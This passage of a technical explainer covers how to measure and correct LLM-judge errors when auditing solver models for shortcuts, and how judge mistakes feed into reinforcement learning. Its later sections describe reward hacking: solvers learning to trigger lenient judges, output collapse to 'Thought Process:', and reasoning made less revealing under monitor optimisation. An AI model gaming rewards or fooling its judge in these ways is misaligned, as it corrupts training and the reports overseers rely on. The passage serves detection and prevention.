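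### Why error rates cannot be borrowed

EvoTD's judge rejected 197 of 1,568 correct programs, or 12.6%, and Ye and colleagues published no error rates for it. It is tempting to borrow some:

| Sensitivity | Specificity | Corrected rate for EvoTD |
|---|---|---|
| 0.61 | 0.83 (the panel above) | −10% |
| 0.90 | 0.90 | 3.2% |
| 0.70 | 0.95 | 11.6% |
| 0.50 | 0.99 | 23.6% |

The first result is impossible because a judge with the panel's specificity would flag about 264 of the 1,568 programs even if none took a shortcut, and EvoTD's judge flagged fewer. Its specificity must therefore be higher, at least about 87% if the judge does better than chance. The published counts can't establish more than that. The other three rows rest on assumptions, all fairly believable, and give shortcut rates from 3% to 24%.

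An impossible answer such as −10% is easy to notice, but borrowed error rates can also produce a believable answer that is wrong. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) gives an example in which a judge graded two models' answers to biology questions. The first model was 4.8 percentage points more accurate, but the judge's raw verdicts put it 12.7 points behind. Correcting both models' scores with one shared set of error rates put it 33.0 points behind, with a 95% interval from 19.4 to 49.3. The correction made the mistake worse because the judge was much better at grading the second model than the first.

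A developer who compares a solver before and after training could make the same mistake. Training can change how the solver writes and which shortcuts it takes, so each version needs its own expert labels.

Fiedler recommends checking the formula's denominator, sensitivity + specificity − 1, before trusting any corrected figure. This quantity, Youden's J, is 1 for a perfect judge and 0 for one that guesses. For Ren and colleagues' panel, it was 0.59 in mathematics but 0.19 in chemistry. Dividing by 0.19 multiplies any error in the flagged rate by about five.

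### Prediction-powered inference

A second method, prediction-powered inference (PPI), doesn't require estimating the judge's sensitivity and specificity. Experts label a random sample of the rollouts, and the auditor measures how far the judge's rate is from the experts' rate in that sample, then adjusts the judge's rate for the rest by the same amount. Angelopoulos and colleagues introduced PPI in 2023.

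Suppose that experts had labelled 200 of EvoTD's 1,568 programs at random, with these invented results:

| | Experts: shortcut | Experts: genuine | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judge flagged | 18 | 7 | 25 |
| Judge passed | 12 | 163 | 175 |
| Total | 30 | 170 | 200 |

In the sample, the judge flagged 12.5% and the experts found shortcuts in 15.0%, so the judge's rate was 2.5 points too low. It flagged 172 of the other 1,368 programs, or 12.6%. Adding 2.5 points gives an estimate of 15.1%.

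A refinement called PPI++ decides how much to rely on the judge. It starts from the experts' rate and adds only part of the difference between the judge's flagged rates in the two groups:

estimate = experts' rate + λ × (flagged rate in the rest − flagged rate in the sample)

Setting λ = 1 gives ordinary PPI, and setting λ = 0 leaves out the judge's verdicts. The best value, about 0.57 here, depends on how closely those verdicts follow the experts'.

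All the methods give nearly the same estimate from these invented labels, but their margins differ:

| Method | Estimate | 95% margin |
|---|---|---|
| Experts' 200 labels alone | 15.0% | ±4.9 points |
| Standard correction | 15.1% | ±7.3 points |
| PPI | 15.1% | ±4.6 points |
| PPI++ | 15.0% | ±4.1 points |

The standard correction does worse than not using the judge at all. It uses the labels only to estimate the judge's error rates, so it ignores the most direct evidence in the sample, that 30 of 200 programs took a shortcut. It then divides by a J of 0.56, which increases the remaining uncertainty.

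In *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation*, Chen, Lu and colleagues (2026) prove that PPI has a smaller variance than the standard correction in large samples unless the judge is perfect. They also compared the methods on people's choices between pairs of chatbot responses, using 10% of the choices as labels. Over 1,000 random splits, the 90% intervals were on average 27 to 30 points wide with PPI++ and 76 to 96 points wide with the standard correction. Intervals based on raw verdicts were narrow, but for some judges and pairs of models they never contained the true rate.

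Lee and colleagues nevertheless prefer the standard correction, because PPI assumes that the labelled sample has the same shortcut rate as the unlabelled rollouts. If an auditor labels 200 rollouts in March and reuses them in June, after the solver has picked up new shortcuts, PPI will be biased, but the standard correction won't be if the judge's error rates have stayed the same. Fiedler's biology example gives reason to doubt that they will. Labelling a fresh random sample of the rollouts being audited avoids both problems, and PPI++ is then the better choice.

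### Several rollouts from one task

If EvoTD's 1,568 rollouts were independent, the sampling error on its 12.6% rate would be about ±1.6 percentage points (1.96 × √(0.126 × 0.874 / 1,568)). Correcting the rate for the judge's errors, with a sensitivity of 0.70 and a specificity of 0.95, widens this to ±2.5 points, even if both values are exact.

But the rollouts are probably not independent. When a task's lists are short enough to scan, the model can scan them in every rollout of that task, so a second rollout adds little information. Ye and colleagues train with 16 rollouts per task and do not report how many tasks the 1,568 rollouts came from.

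With k rollouts per task and a correlation ρ between verdicts on the same task, the margin grows by a factor of √(1 + (k − 1)ρ). If the programs came from 98 tasks with 16 rollouts each and ρ were 0.5, the factor would be 2.9 and the margin ±4.8 points. The 1,568 rollouts would carry about as much information as 184 independent ones. If every rollout of a task used the same method, the margin would be ±6.6 points.

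An auditor can avoid guessing ρ by resampling whole tasks. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) used this approach, known as a cluster bootstrap, in a study of peer reviews for 82 papers. GPT-5.4 judged whether pairs from different reviewers were similar. It correctly classified 61 of the 70 pairs labelled similar and 91 of the 94 labelled not similar. To get an interval, the researchers drew 82 papers at random with replacement, kept all the pairs from each paper drawn, and recalculated the share the model classified as similar. They also redrew the sensitivity and specificity to reflect the small number of labels, then applied the standard correction. They repeated this 10,000 times and took the middle 95% of the results.

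In a skill audit, tasks take the place of papers. But Arawjo (2026), in *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results*, warns against bootstrap intervals for samples of fewer than 100 items, so an audit of 30 tasks needs another method or more tasks. Experts should also label rollouts from as many tasks as possible, because the judge's mistakes are likely to cluster by task too.

The auditor must also decide whether the rate should describe rollouts or tasks. An easy task may contribute 16 correct rollouts and a hard task only one, so a rate per rollout mostly describes the easy tasks. That rate is the right one for measuring what training reinforced. To describe the tasks themselves, the auditor should average within each task first, or report the share of tasks on which any rollout took a shortcut. Labels on single rollouts can't directly correct that share. *Statistically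 Reliable LLM-Based Ranking Evaluation via Prediction-Powered Inference* (2026) describes the same problem in search engines, where people label documents but each score is for a query, and notes that standard PPI cannot handle it. The simplest solution is to have experts label every correct rollout of each sampled task.

### Which rollouts the experts should label

Many auditors would naturally send the flagged rollouts to the experts. That shows how many flags are right, but not how many shortcuts the judge missed. The experts need to see both groups, and the auditor can then combine the results:

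true rate = flagged rate × share of flags confirmed + unflagged rate × share of unflagged rollouts that are shortcuts

Ren and colleagues used this formula with their early judge. In physics, experts confirmed 53.6% of its flags and found shortcuts in 16.7% of the solutions it had passed. The judge had flagged about 13% of the physics solutions by the three strongest models. The formula gives a shortcut rate of 0.13 × 0.536 + 0.87 × 0.167, or about 22%, most of it from solutions the judge had passed.

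The formula works even if the experts see far more flagged rollouts than a random sample would contain, because it estimates the shares separately for flagged and unflagged rollouts. Sensitivity and specificity, however, depend on how much of the sample was flagged. In Ren and colleagues' labelled sample, the early judge had flagged 36% of the solutions, and its sensitivity was 63% and its specificity 79%. If it had flagged 20% of a population, and experts found shortcuts at the same rates within the flagged and unflagged groups, its sensitivity would be 43% and its specificity 89%. The published figures for the final panel are probably distorted in a similar way, since the researchers used the early judge's verdicts to choose the sample. The 35.2% shortcut rate also describes only that sample.

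With 200 labels for the invented EvoTD audit, the best split is about 40 flagged programs and 160 unflagged ones, which gives a margin of ±4.0 points. A purely random sample gives ±4.1 points, so random sampling is a good default. An even split gives ±4.6 points because the unflagged group is seven times as large, and a small error in its shortcut rate has a large effect on the total. Random sampling works poorly when flags are rare. If the judge flags 2% of rollouts, 200 random labels will include only about four flagged ones. The auditor should then sample the two groups separately and record the size of each group.

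If experts check 100 unflagged rollouts and find no shortcuts, up to 3% of all unflagged rollouts could still contain shortcuts (95% confidence limit).

### How many labels a margin needs

Halving the margin takes four times as many labels. For a true rate of 15% and the invented judge, with plenty of judged rollouts and only one label per task, the approximate numbers are:

| 95% margin | Experts alone | Standard correction | PPI++ |
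|---|---|---|---|
| ±5 points | 200 | 340 | 125 |
| ±3 points | 540 | 950 | 350 |
| ±2 points | 1,220 | 2,140 | 780 |

If the auditor uses PPI++, the judge reduces the number of labels needed from experts by about a third. *Industrializing Prediction-Powered Inference* (2026) expresses this saving as an effective sample size, the number of labels that would give the same margin without a judge. In the invented audit, 200 labels have an effective sample size of about 293.

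A weak judge may not be worth correcting. According to a formula from Lee and colleagues, a judge with equal sensitivity and specificity needs about 85% on both for the standard correction to beat expert labels alone when the true rate is 50%, the most favourable case. When the true rate is 10%, it needs about 93%. None of the seven judges they tested on chatbot comparisons met the requirement, although GPT-4.1-mini did on an easier set.

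PPI++ handles weak judges better, but Arawjo suggests using a judge only if the squared correlation between its scores and people's is at least 0.4, and rejecting it below 0.2. The squared correlation is about 0.20 for Ren and colleagues' panel and 0.36 for the invented judge. Arawjo's software also requires at least 15 human labels, though a usefully narrow error margin takes far more.

The auditor should choose the number of labels in advance, because an ordinary confidence interval is valid only when the sample size is fixed. If the auditor keeps adding labels until the interval looks good, it will be too narrow.

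Sometimes a developer needs to know only whether the rate of shortcuts is below some limit, such as 20%. Feng, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Noisy but Valid*, convert that limit into a flagged rate. If 20% of the programs were shortcuts, the invented judge would flag 15.3% of them. Allowing for chance in which programs were sampled lowers the cutoff to 13.7%, and the judge would pass because it flagged 12.6%. But its sensitivity was estimated from only 30 known shortcuts. Once the test also allows for uncertainty in the judge's two error rates, the cutoff falls to 11.4%, and the developer can no longer claim that the rate is below 20%. Feng and colleagues accept less power than PPI in exchange for showing what the judge gets wrong.

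### What to report

High agreement with experts does not make raw verdicts safe to use. Arawjo describes a judge with "substantial agreement" whose scores produced a highly significant difference that did not exist. Fiedler's checklist for reporting judged results asks for the error rates, the design of the labelled sample and the source of the uncertainty. Adapted to a skill audit, with figures from the invented example, a report should state:

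- The rollouts audited: how many there were, how many tasks they came from, which solver wrote them and at what stage of training.
- The raw result: 197 of 1,568 flagged, or 12.6%.
- The labels: 200 chosen at random, how many experts judged each one, and how often they disagreed before settling on a verdict.
- All four counts comparing the judge with the experts: 18, 7, 12 and 163. Readers can recalculate everything else from these.
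- Sensitivity and specificity with intervals: 60% (42% to 75%) and 96% (92% to 98%).
- The corrected rate, the method and the margin: 15.0% ± 4.1 points by PPI++, or wider if several rollouts came from the same task.
- What the margin covers. It allows for chance in the choice of rollouts and labels, but not for mistakes by the experts.
- For a comparison between solvers or training stages, separate labels for each and an interval for the difference.
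- Results for each skill that has enough labels, and a plain statement of which skills do not.

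## Using the verdicts in training

A developer can record a judge's verdicts without acting on them, or use them to drop or repair a task, drop a rollout, or lower a rollout's reward. The same mistake by the judge may do little harm in one use and a lot in another.

### What the judge's mistakes cost

| Response to a "shortcut" verdict | If the solution was genuine | If the judge misses a shortcut instead |
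|---|---|---|
| Drop or repair the task | The developer loses a sound task or pays for a needless repair | The task keeps rewarding the shortcut |
| Drop the rollout | The solver loses a good example | The solver learns from a bad example |
| Lower the reward | Training discourages the skill | Training reinforces the shortcut, and the solver may learn what the judge overlooks |
| Only record it | The reported rate is too high | The reported rate is too low |

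A false alarm about a task usually does little harm, because the proposer can write another. Dropping a single rollout leaves the task in place, where it can reward the same shortcut again, so a developer who confirms a shortcut should also check the task. Only recording the verdicts is the safest use, since expert labels can correct the recorded rate, but it doesn't change what the solver learns.

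In reinforcement learning, the details of dropping a rollout matter. Take the earlier group of eight rollouts on the short-list task, in which all four scans pass and two of the four binary searches pass. Each rollout's score is its reward minus the group's average:

| What the developer does with the scans | Total score for scans | Total score for binary searches |
|---|---|---|
| Leaves them alone | +1 | −1 |
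| Removes them after calculating the scores | None | −1 |
| Removes them before calculating the scores | None | 0 |
| Halves their reward | 0 | 0 |
| Gives them no reward | −1 | +1 |

Removing the scans after calculating the average reward still discourages binary search, because the scans have already raised that average. Halving the reward for scans only removes the preference for scanning. To favour binary search, the developer has to bring the average reward for a scan below 0.5, the average for a binary search in this example.

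The judge's errors narrow that difference. If flagged rollouts get no reward, the average reward for a binary search is its pass rate times the judge's specificity, and the average for a scan is its pass rate times the share of scans the judge misses. With the overall error rates of Ren and colleagues' panel, binary search averages 0.5 × 0.83 = 0.42 and scanning averages 1 × 0.39 = 0.39, so training would barely favour the target skill. With the panel's error rates in chemistry, binary search averages 0.38 and scanning averages 0.56, so training would still favour the scan.

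### How filtering removes unusual methods

A judge is probably more likely to raise a false alarm when a solution uses an unfamiliar method. Suppose 5% of correct solutions use an unusual but valid method, and the judge wrongly flags 60% of those and 10% of the rest. Filtering cuts the unusual method's share from 5% to 2.3%. If the solver learns to reproduce the filtered mix and the developer filters its new solutions in the same way, the share falls to 1.0% after the second round and 0.5% after the third.

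Meanwhile, the judge's measured specificity would rise from 87.5% towards 90%, because there would be fewer unusual solutions for it to misjudge. A developer watching only that number would think the judge was improving. It is safer to send solutions that use unlisted methods to a person, as the written standard requires, and to leave their reward unchanged until that person decides.

### Filtering examples for imitation

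Tan and colleagues repair failed tasks but discard failed rollouts. The agent starts again in a fresh workspace without being told why it failed. This keeps the judge's feedback out of the training examples, so the solver doesn't learn to depend on hints it won't have later. The 84.9% acceptance rate does not show how strict the judge was, because each combination of task, model and agent program could use several attempts.

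They trained two small open models to imitate the accepted rollouts. Scores rose in all 16 comparisons across four benchmarks, by 3.2 to 18.9 points out of 100. To test whether the checks mattered, they also built a comparable set of tasks and rollouts without any verification or repair, and trained one of the models separately on each set. The unchecked data lowered the average score on all four benchmarks, while the checked data raised it on all four. Average scores were 11.9 to 24.6 points higher with the checked data than with the unchecked data. On a benchmark of documents, videos and other products, the checked data added only 5.1 points, so the unchecked data must have lowered the score by at least 6.8.

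This is good evidence for checking synthetic data, but weaker evidence for using a judge to check skill use. The comparison removed every check at once, from running the reference solution to confirming that the agent finished the task, so broken tasks and failed attempts could account for much of the damage. Tan and colleagues do not report results with each stage removed separately. A more informative test of the skill judge would compare training on two equal-sized sets of correct rollouts, only one of which the judge had filtered.

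On two of the benchmarks, training added 8.7 to 18.9 points when the model had the relevant skill files, but only 0.5 to 5.7 points when it did not. The model had mostly learned to use files rather than absorbing the techniques in them. This fits the purpose of the filter, but unfiltered correct rollouts might have produced the same pattern, since the agents that wrote them also had the files.

### Rewarding the reasoning

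Mang, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Curing "Miracle Steps" in LLM Mathematical Reasoning with Rubric Rewards*, put a judge's opinion directly into the reward. They began with a four-billion-parameter Qwen3 model that they had trained on final answers alone. Four annotators, working from categories that a model had helped to identify, examined its correct answers for unsound reasoning:

| Category | Example | Count |
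|---|---|---|
| Neglected preconditions | Dividing by x without checking that x is not zero | 34 |
| Numerical coincidence | Cancelling the sixes in 16/64 to get 1/4 | 22 |
| Overgeneralisation | Testing n = 1, 2 and 3, then asserting a rule for every n | 21 |
| Miracle steps | Writing the right answer after confused working that does not lead to it | 21 |
| Unverified assumptions | Assuming that a triangle is equilateral, which happens to be the best case | 18 |
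| Outcome irrelevance | Finding x = −5 instead of 5 when the question asks for \|x\| | 15 |

Not all of these count as shortcuts in a skill audit. A solver that jumps to the answer has probably skipped the intended work, but one that gets a sign wrong may have done all of it.

To investigate the miracle steps, Mang and colleagues made the model answer without reasoning and collected its 64 most likely answers. These included the correct answer for 83% of the problems with miracle steps, compared with 63% of those with other kinds of unsound solution. They suspect that the model had memorised many of the answers, but could not confirm this without its full training data.

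For the new reward, Gemini 2.5 Pro wrote a ten-point marking scheme for each problem. The scheme had to accept any valid method and require explicit links between steps. Gemini then scored sample solutions, and a second small model learned to imitate its scores. People checked 1,320 of Gemini's scores and found 12 too high and 7 too low. The small model was much less reliable, and 17.6% of the solutions it gave full marks were unsound.

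The solver trained on these marks did better than the one trained on answers alone. On the 2024 problems from the AIME competition, the chance that at least one of 1,024 attempts had both a correct answer and sound reasoning rose from 26.7% to 62.6%. The chance of at least one correct answer, regardless of the reasoning, rose from about 58% to 84%, so the new reward improved the answers as well as the reasoning.

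Gemini wrote the schemes, supplied the scores behind the reward, and also judged whether the reasoning in these results was sound. On 859 correct answers with human labels, it agreed with people on 88.4% of the new solver's solutions and 87.9% of the old solver's. These similar rates suggest that Gemini did not favour solutions that matched its own preferences, which was a risk because it had all three roles.

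Mang and colleagues' published counts show that Gemini caught 295 of 304 unsound solutions but also flagged 93 of 555 sound ones, so about a quarter of its flags were wrong. Deleting every rollout it flagged would discard about one in six of the sound solutions. They also conclude from these labels that Gemini makes very few false accusations, but the 98.1% precision they cite is the share of the solutions Gemini passed that were sound.

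The mix of errors changed too. Miracle steps fell from 175 to 50, and neglected preconditions from 232 to 113. These counts probably overstate the improvement, because they exclude unsound solutions to which Gemini had given full marks, on the grounds that the reward could not have prevented them. Errors that did not affect the answer rose from 67 to 118, and one problem helps explain why. In it, a point goes through six rounds of the same moves, and the solver must work out where it started. The old solver undid only two rounds, but got the right answer because every two rounds return the point to its starting position. The new solver identified that pattern and used it correctly, then made a mistake while checking its answer.

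The marking scheme is method-neutral, so it does not penalize unusual proofs, but it would also give full marks to a clear and correct linear scan. To reward the target skill in a skill audit, the scheme would have to name the tested step and the accepted methods.

### When wrong rewards do little harm

Rewarding bad solutions does not always make a solver worse. In a preregistered experiment, *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky* trained a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen coding model on 250 short Python tasks. Five runs used the tasks' original tests, about three per task, and five otherwise identical runs used a separate set of about 105 per task. The plan counted the weaker original tests as acceptable if models trained with them scored less than 1.5 percentage points lower on unseen tasks.

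After 400 steps, the models trained with the stronger tests were ahead by 0.20 points, with an upper confidence limit of 0.75. Yet the weak tests raised the training reward by 8.37 points. They rewarded 2,821 programs that failed the stronger tests, and an audit found that 47.6% of those programs were wrong. Most of the others failed because the tests were faulty or ambiguous, or because the programs ran too slowly.

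The effect is small partly because GRPO gives every passing program in a group the same score, so a wrong program is not rewarded more than a right one in the same group. This does not help when every passing program is wrong, which happened in about 12% of the groups with at least one pass. Even so, the share of rewarded programs that were wrong did not grow. The untrained model already wrote the same kinds of wrong program, and it did not converge on one of them during training. On the task that produced the most persistent errors, all 55 wrong programs were different. Runs of 800 steps with two other small models also showed no growth, although for one of them the test could easily have missed a modest rise.

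The result suggests that wrong rewards don't always do damage, but it covers only small models and short tasks, and it measures correctness rather than method. A solver that had learned to scan every list would score just as well on unseen tasks whose tests also accept scans. Shortcuts may also spread more easily than bugs, because scanning works on every task with short lists, while a wrong program that passes one task's tests rarely helps on the next.

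The same experiment shows a way to find weak tasks with little compute. Before training, the researcher sampled 16 programs per task from the untrained model and calculated what share of the passing ones failed the stronger tests. That share predicted well which tasks would later reward wrong code, with a rank correlation of 0.80. About half of the wrong rewards came from 18 of the 250 tasks. A skill auditor can likewise sample the untrained solver, have the judge name the method each solution uses, and repair the tasks with the most shortcuts first. The sample won't reveal shortcuts that the solver discovers later.

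### When wrong rewards build up

*Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026) reviewed 58 studies of reward errors and concluded that the kind of error matters more than how often it occurs. Random errors mostly slow learning. If flagged rollouts get no reward, J from the previous section is the gap between the average rewards for genuine solutions and for shortcuts. Random errors shrink this gap, but training still favours genuine solutions as long as J is above zero.

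Some models can tolerate a lot of this noise. In one of the studies, a Qwen model's score on a mathematics test fell only from 75.9% to 72.0% when the researchers reversed the rewards for 40% of the questions. A Llama model in the same study collapsed at 30%.

Errors that a solver can learn to trigger are far more dangerous. In a controlled arithmetic experiment, a checker that wrongly accepted answers containing the word "python" cut the solver's accuracy from 85.6% to 0.6%. A trigger that worked only half the time did not cause this collapse, because the solver gained too little from it. In another study, the judge tended to approve any response that opened as if about to reason, and 94% of the solver's outputs were eventually just the words "Thought Process:".

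A judge of skill use can have the same weakness. If it accepts any loop with variables called `low` and `high` as binary search, a solver that sometimes uses those names in a linear scan will earn more reward when it does. Training will then make such scans more common, even though the error may have affected only 1% of rollouts when the auditor measured it. A developer should therefore worry most about errors that reliably earn reward across many tasks and already appear occasionally in the solver's rollouts.

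### Why the judge's error rates expire

*Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues, 2026) tracked a judge's mistakes through training. The solver, a seven-billion-parameter Qwen model, answered medical and science questions. A judge scored each answer against a list of weighted criteria, and that score was the reward. Three stronger models from different companies graded the same answers but took no part in training.

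Every 25 steps, Mahmoud and colleagues calculated the weighted share of the criteria newly credited by the training judge since the last check that all three other models rejected. With GPT-4o-mini as the training judge, this share rose from 39% to 65% on medical questions and from 63% to 75% on science questions. With the stronger GPT-OSS-120B, it stayed between 15% and 28%, with no upward trend.

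These percentages are higher than the judge's overall error rate because a judge whose verdict on a criterion keeps changing can credit that criterion as new several times. The rise with the weaker judge is still clear. The training reward did not reveal the problem, since it kept climbing after the solver's score on a separate medical benchmark peaked at step 200. By step 450, that score had lost a quarter of its gain.

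The types of mistake the judge made hardly changed during training. For example, it often credited answers that met only half of a two-part criterion or were merely on the right topic. Expert labels collected before training could have revealed these weaknesses, but not how often the solver would come to rely on them.

A solver can also fool a judge by writing more convincing mistakes. Gupta and Joshi cite a judge that caught 68% of wrong answers from a weaker model but only 17% of those from a stronger one.

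Correcting a judge's verdicts with old error rates can make a rising shortcut rate appear to fall. Suppose a judge has a sensitivity of 60% and a specificity of 96%, and 15% of the correct rollouts are shortcuts. The judge flags 12.4% of the correct rollouts. Later, 40% are shortcuts, but training has made them harder to detect, and the judge's sensitivity has dropped to 17% while its specificity is unchanged. It now flags only 9.2%. Applying the standard correction with the old error rates gives a shortcut rate of 9.3%, so the developer would report an improvement when the true rate had more than doubled.

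Fresh expert labels for each stage of training matter most when the judge supplies the reward. An early sample is worth collecting because the solver can quickly find an easy way to trigger that reward. Optimising a model against a monitor can also make its written reasoning less revealing, so the experts should rely on the code or tool record wherever they can.

### A separate judge for measurement

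Experts can't label every checkpoint, but a second judge can help them decide when to look. Every 20 training steps, *Rubric Dropout* (2026) has the training judge and a stronger judge from another model family grade the same answers to questions unlike those used in training. A growing gap between their scores is the warning sign. If one judge is consistently harsher, there will be a gap from the start, but that difference won't make it grow.

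For a skill audit, both judges can classify the methods in the same random sample of correct rollouts. If the training judge flags fewer shortcuts over time while the measuring judge flags more, the developer should pause and send a sample to experts, including rollouts that both judges accepted. The developer must not use the measuring judge anywhere in training, even to filter examples or choose which checkpoint to keep, because either use would begin to select for solutions that it accepts.

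A separate judge will still miss some problems. If both judges mistake a disguised scan for a binary search, both will give better verdicts as the solver writes more such scans. Any gap in the written standard will also affect both judges. When Mahmoud and colleagues trained with the stronger judge, strong models that graded with the criteria preferred the trained solver, but those that graded without them preferred the original. The trained solver's answers had become more complete but less accurate and less concise, and the criteria mostly rewarded completeness. Experts are more likely to notice such a gap if they describe a solution's method in their own words before reading the standard.
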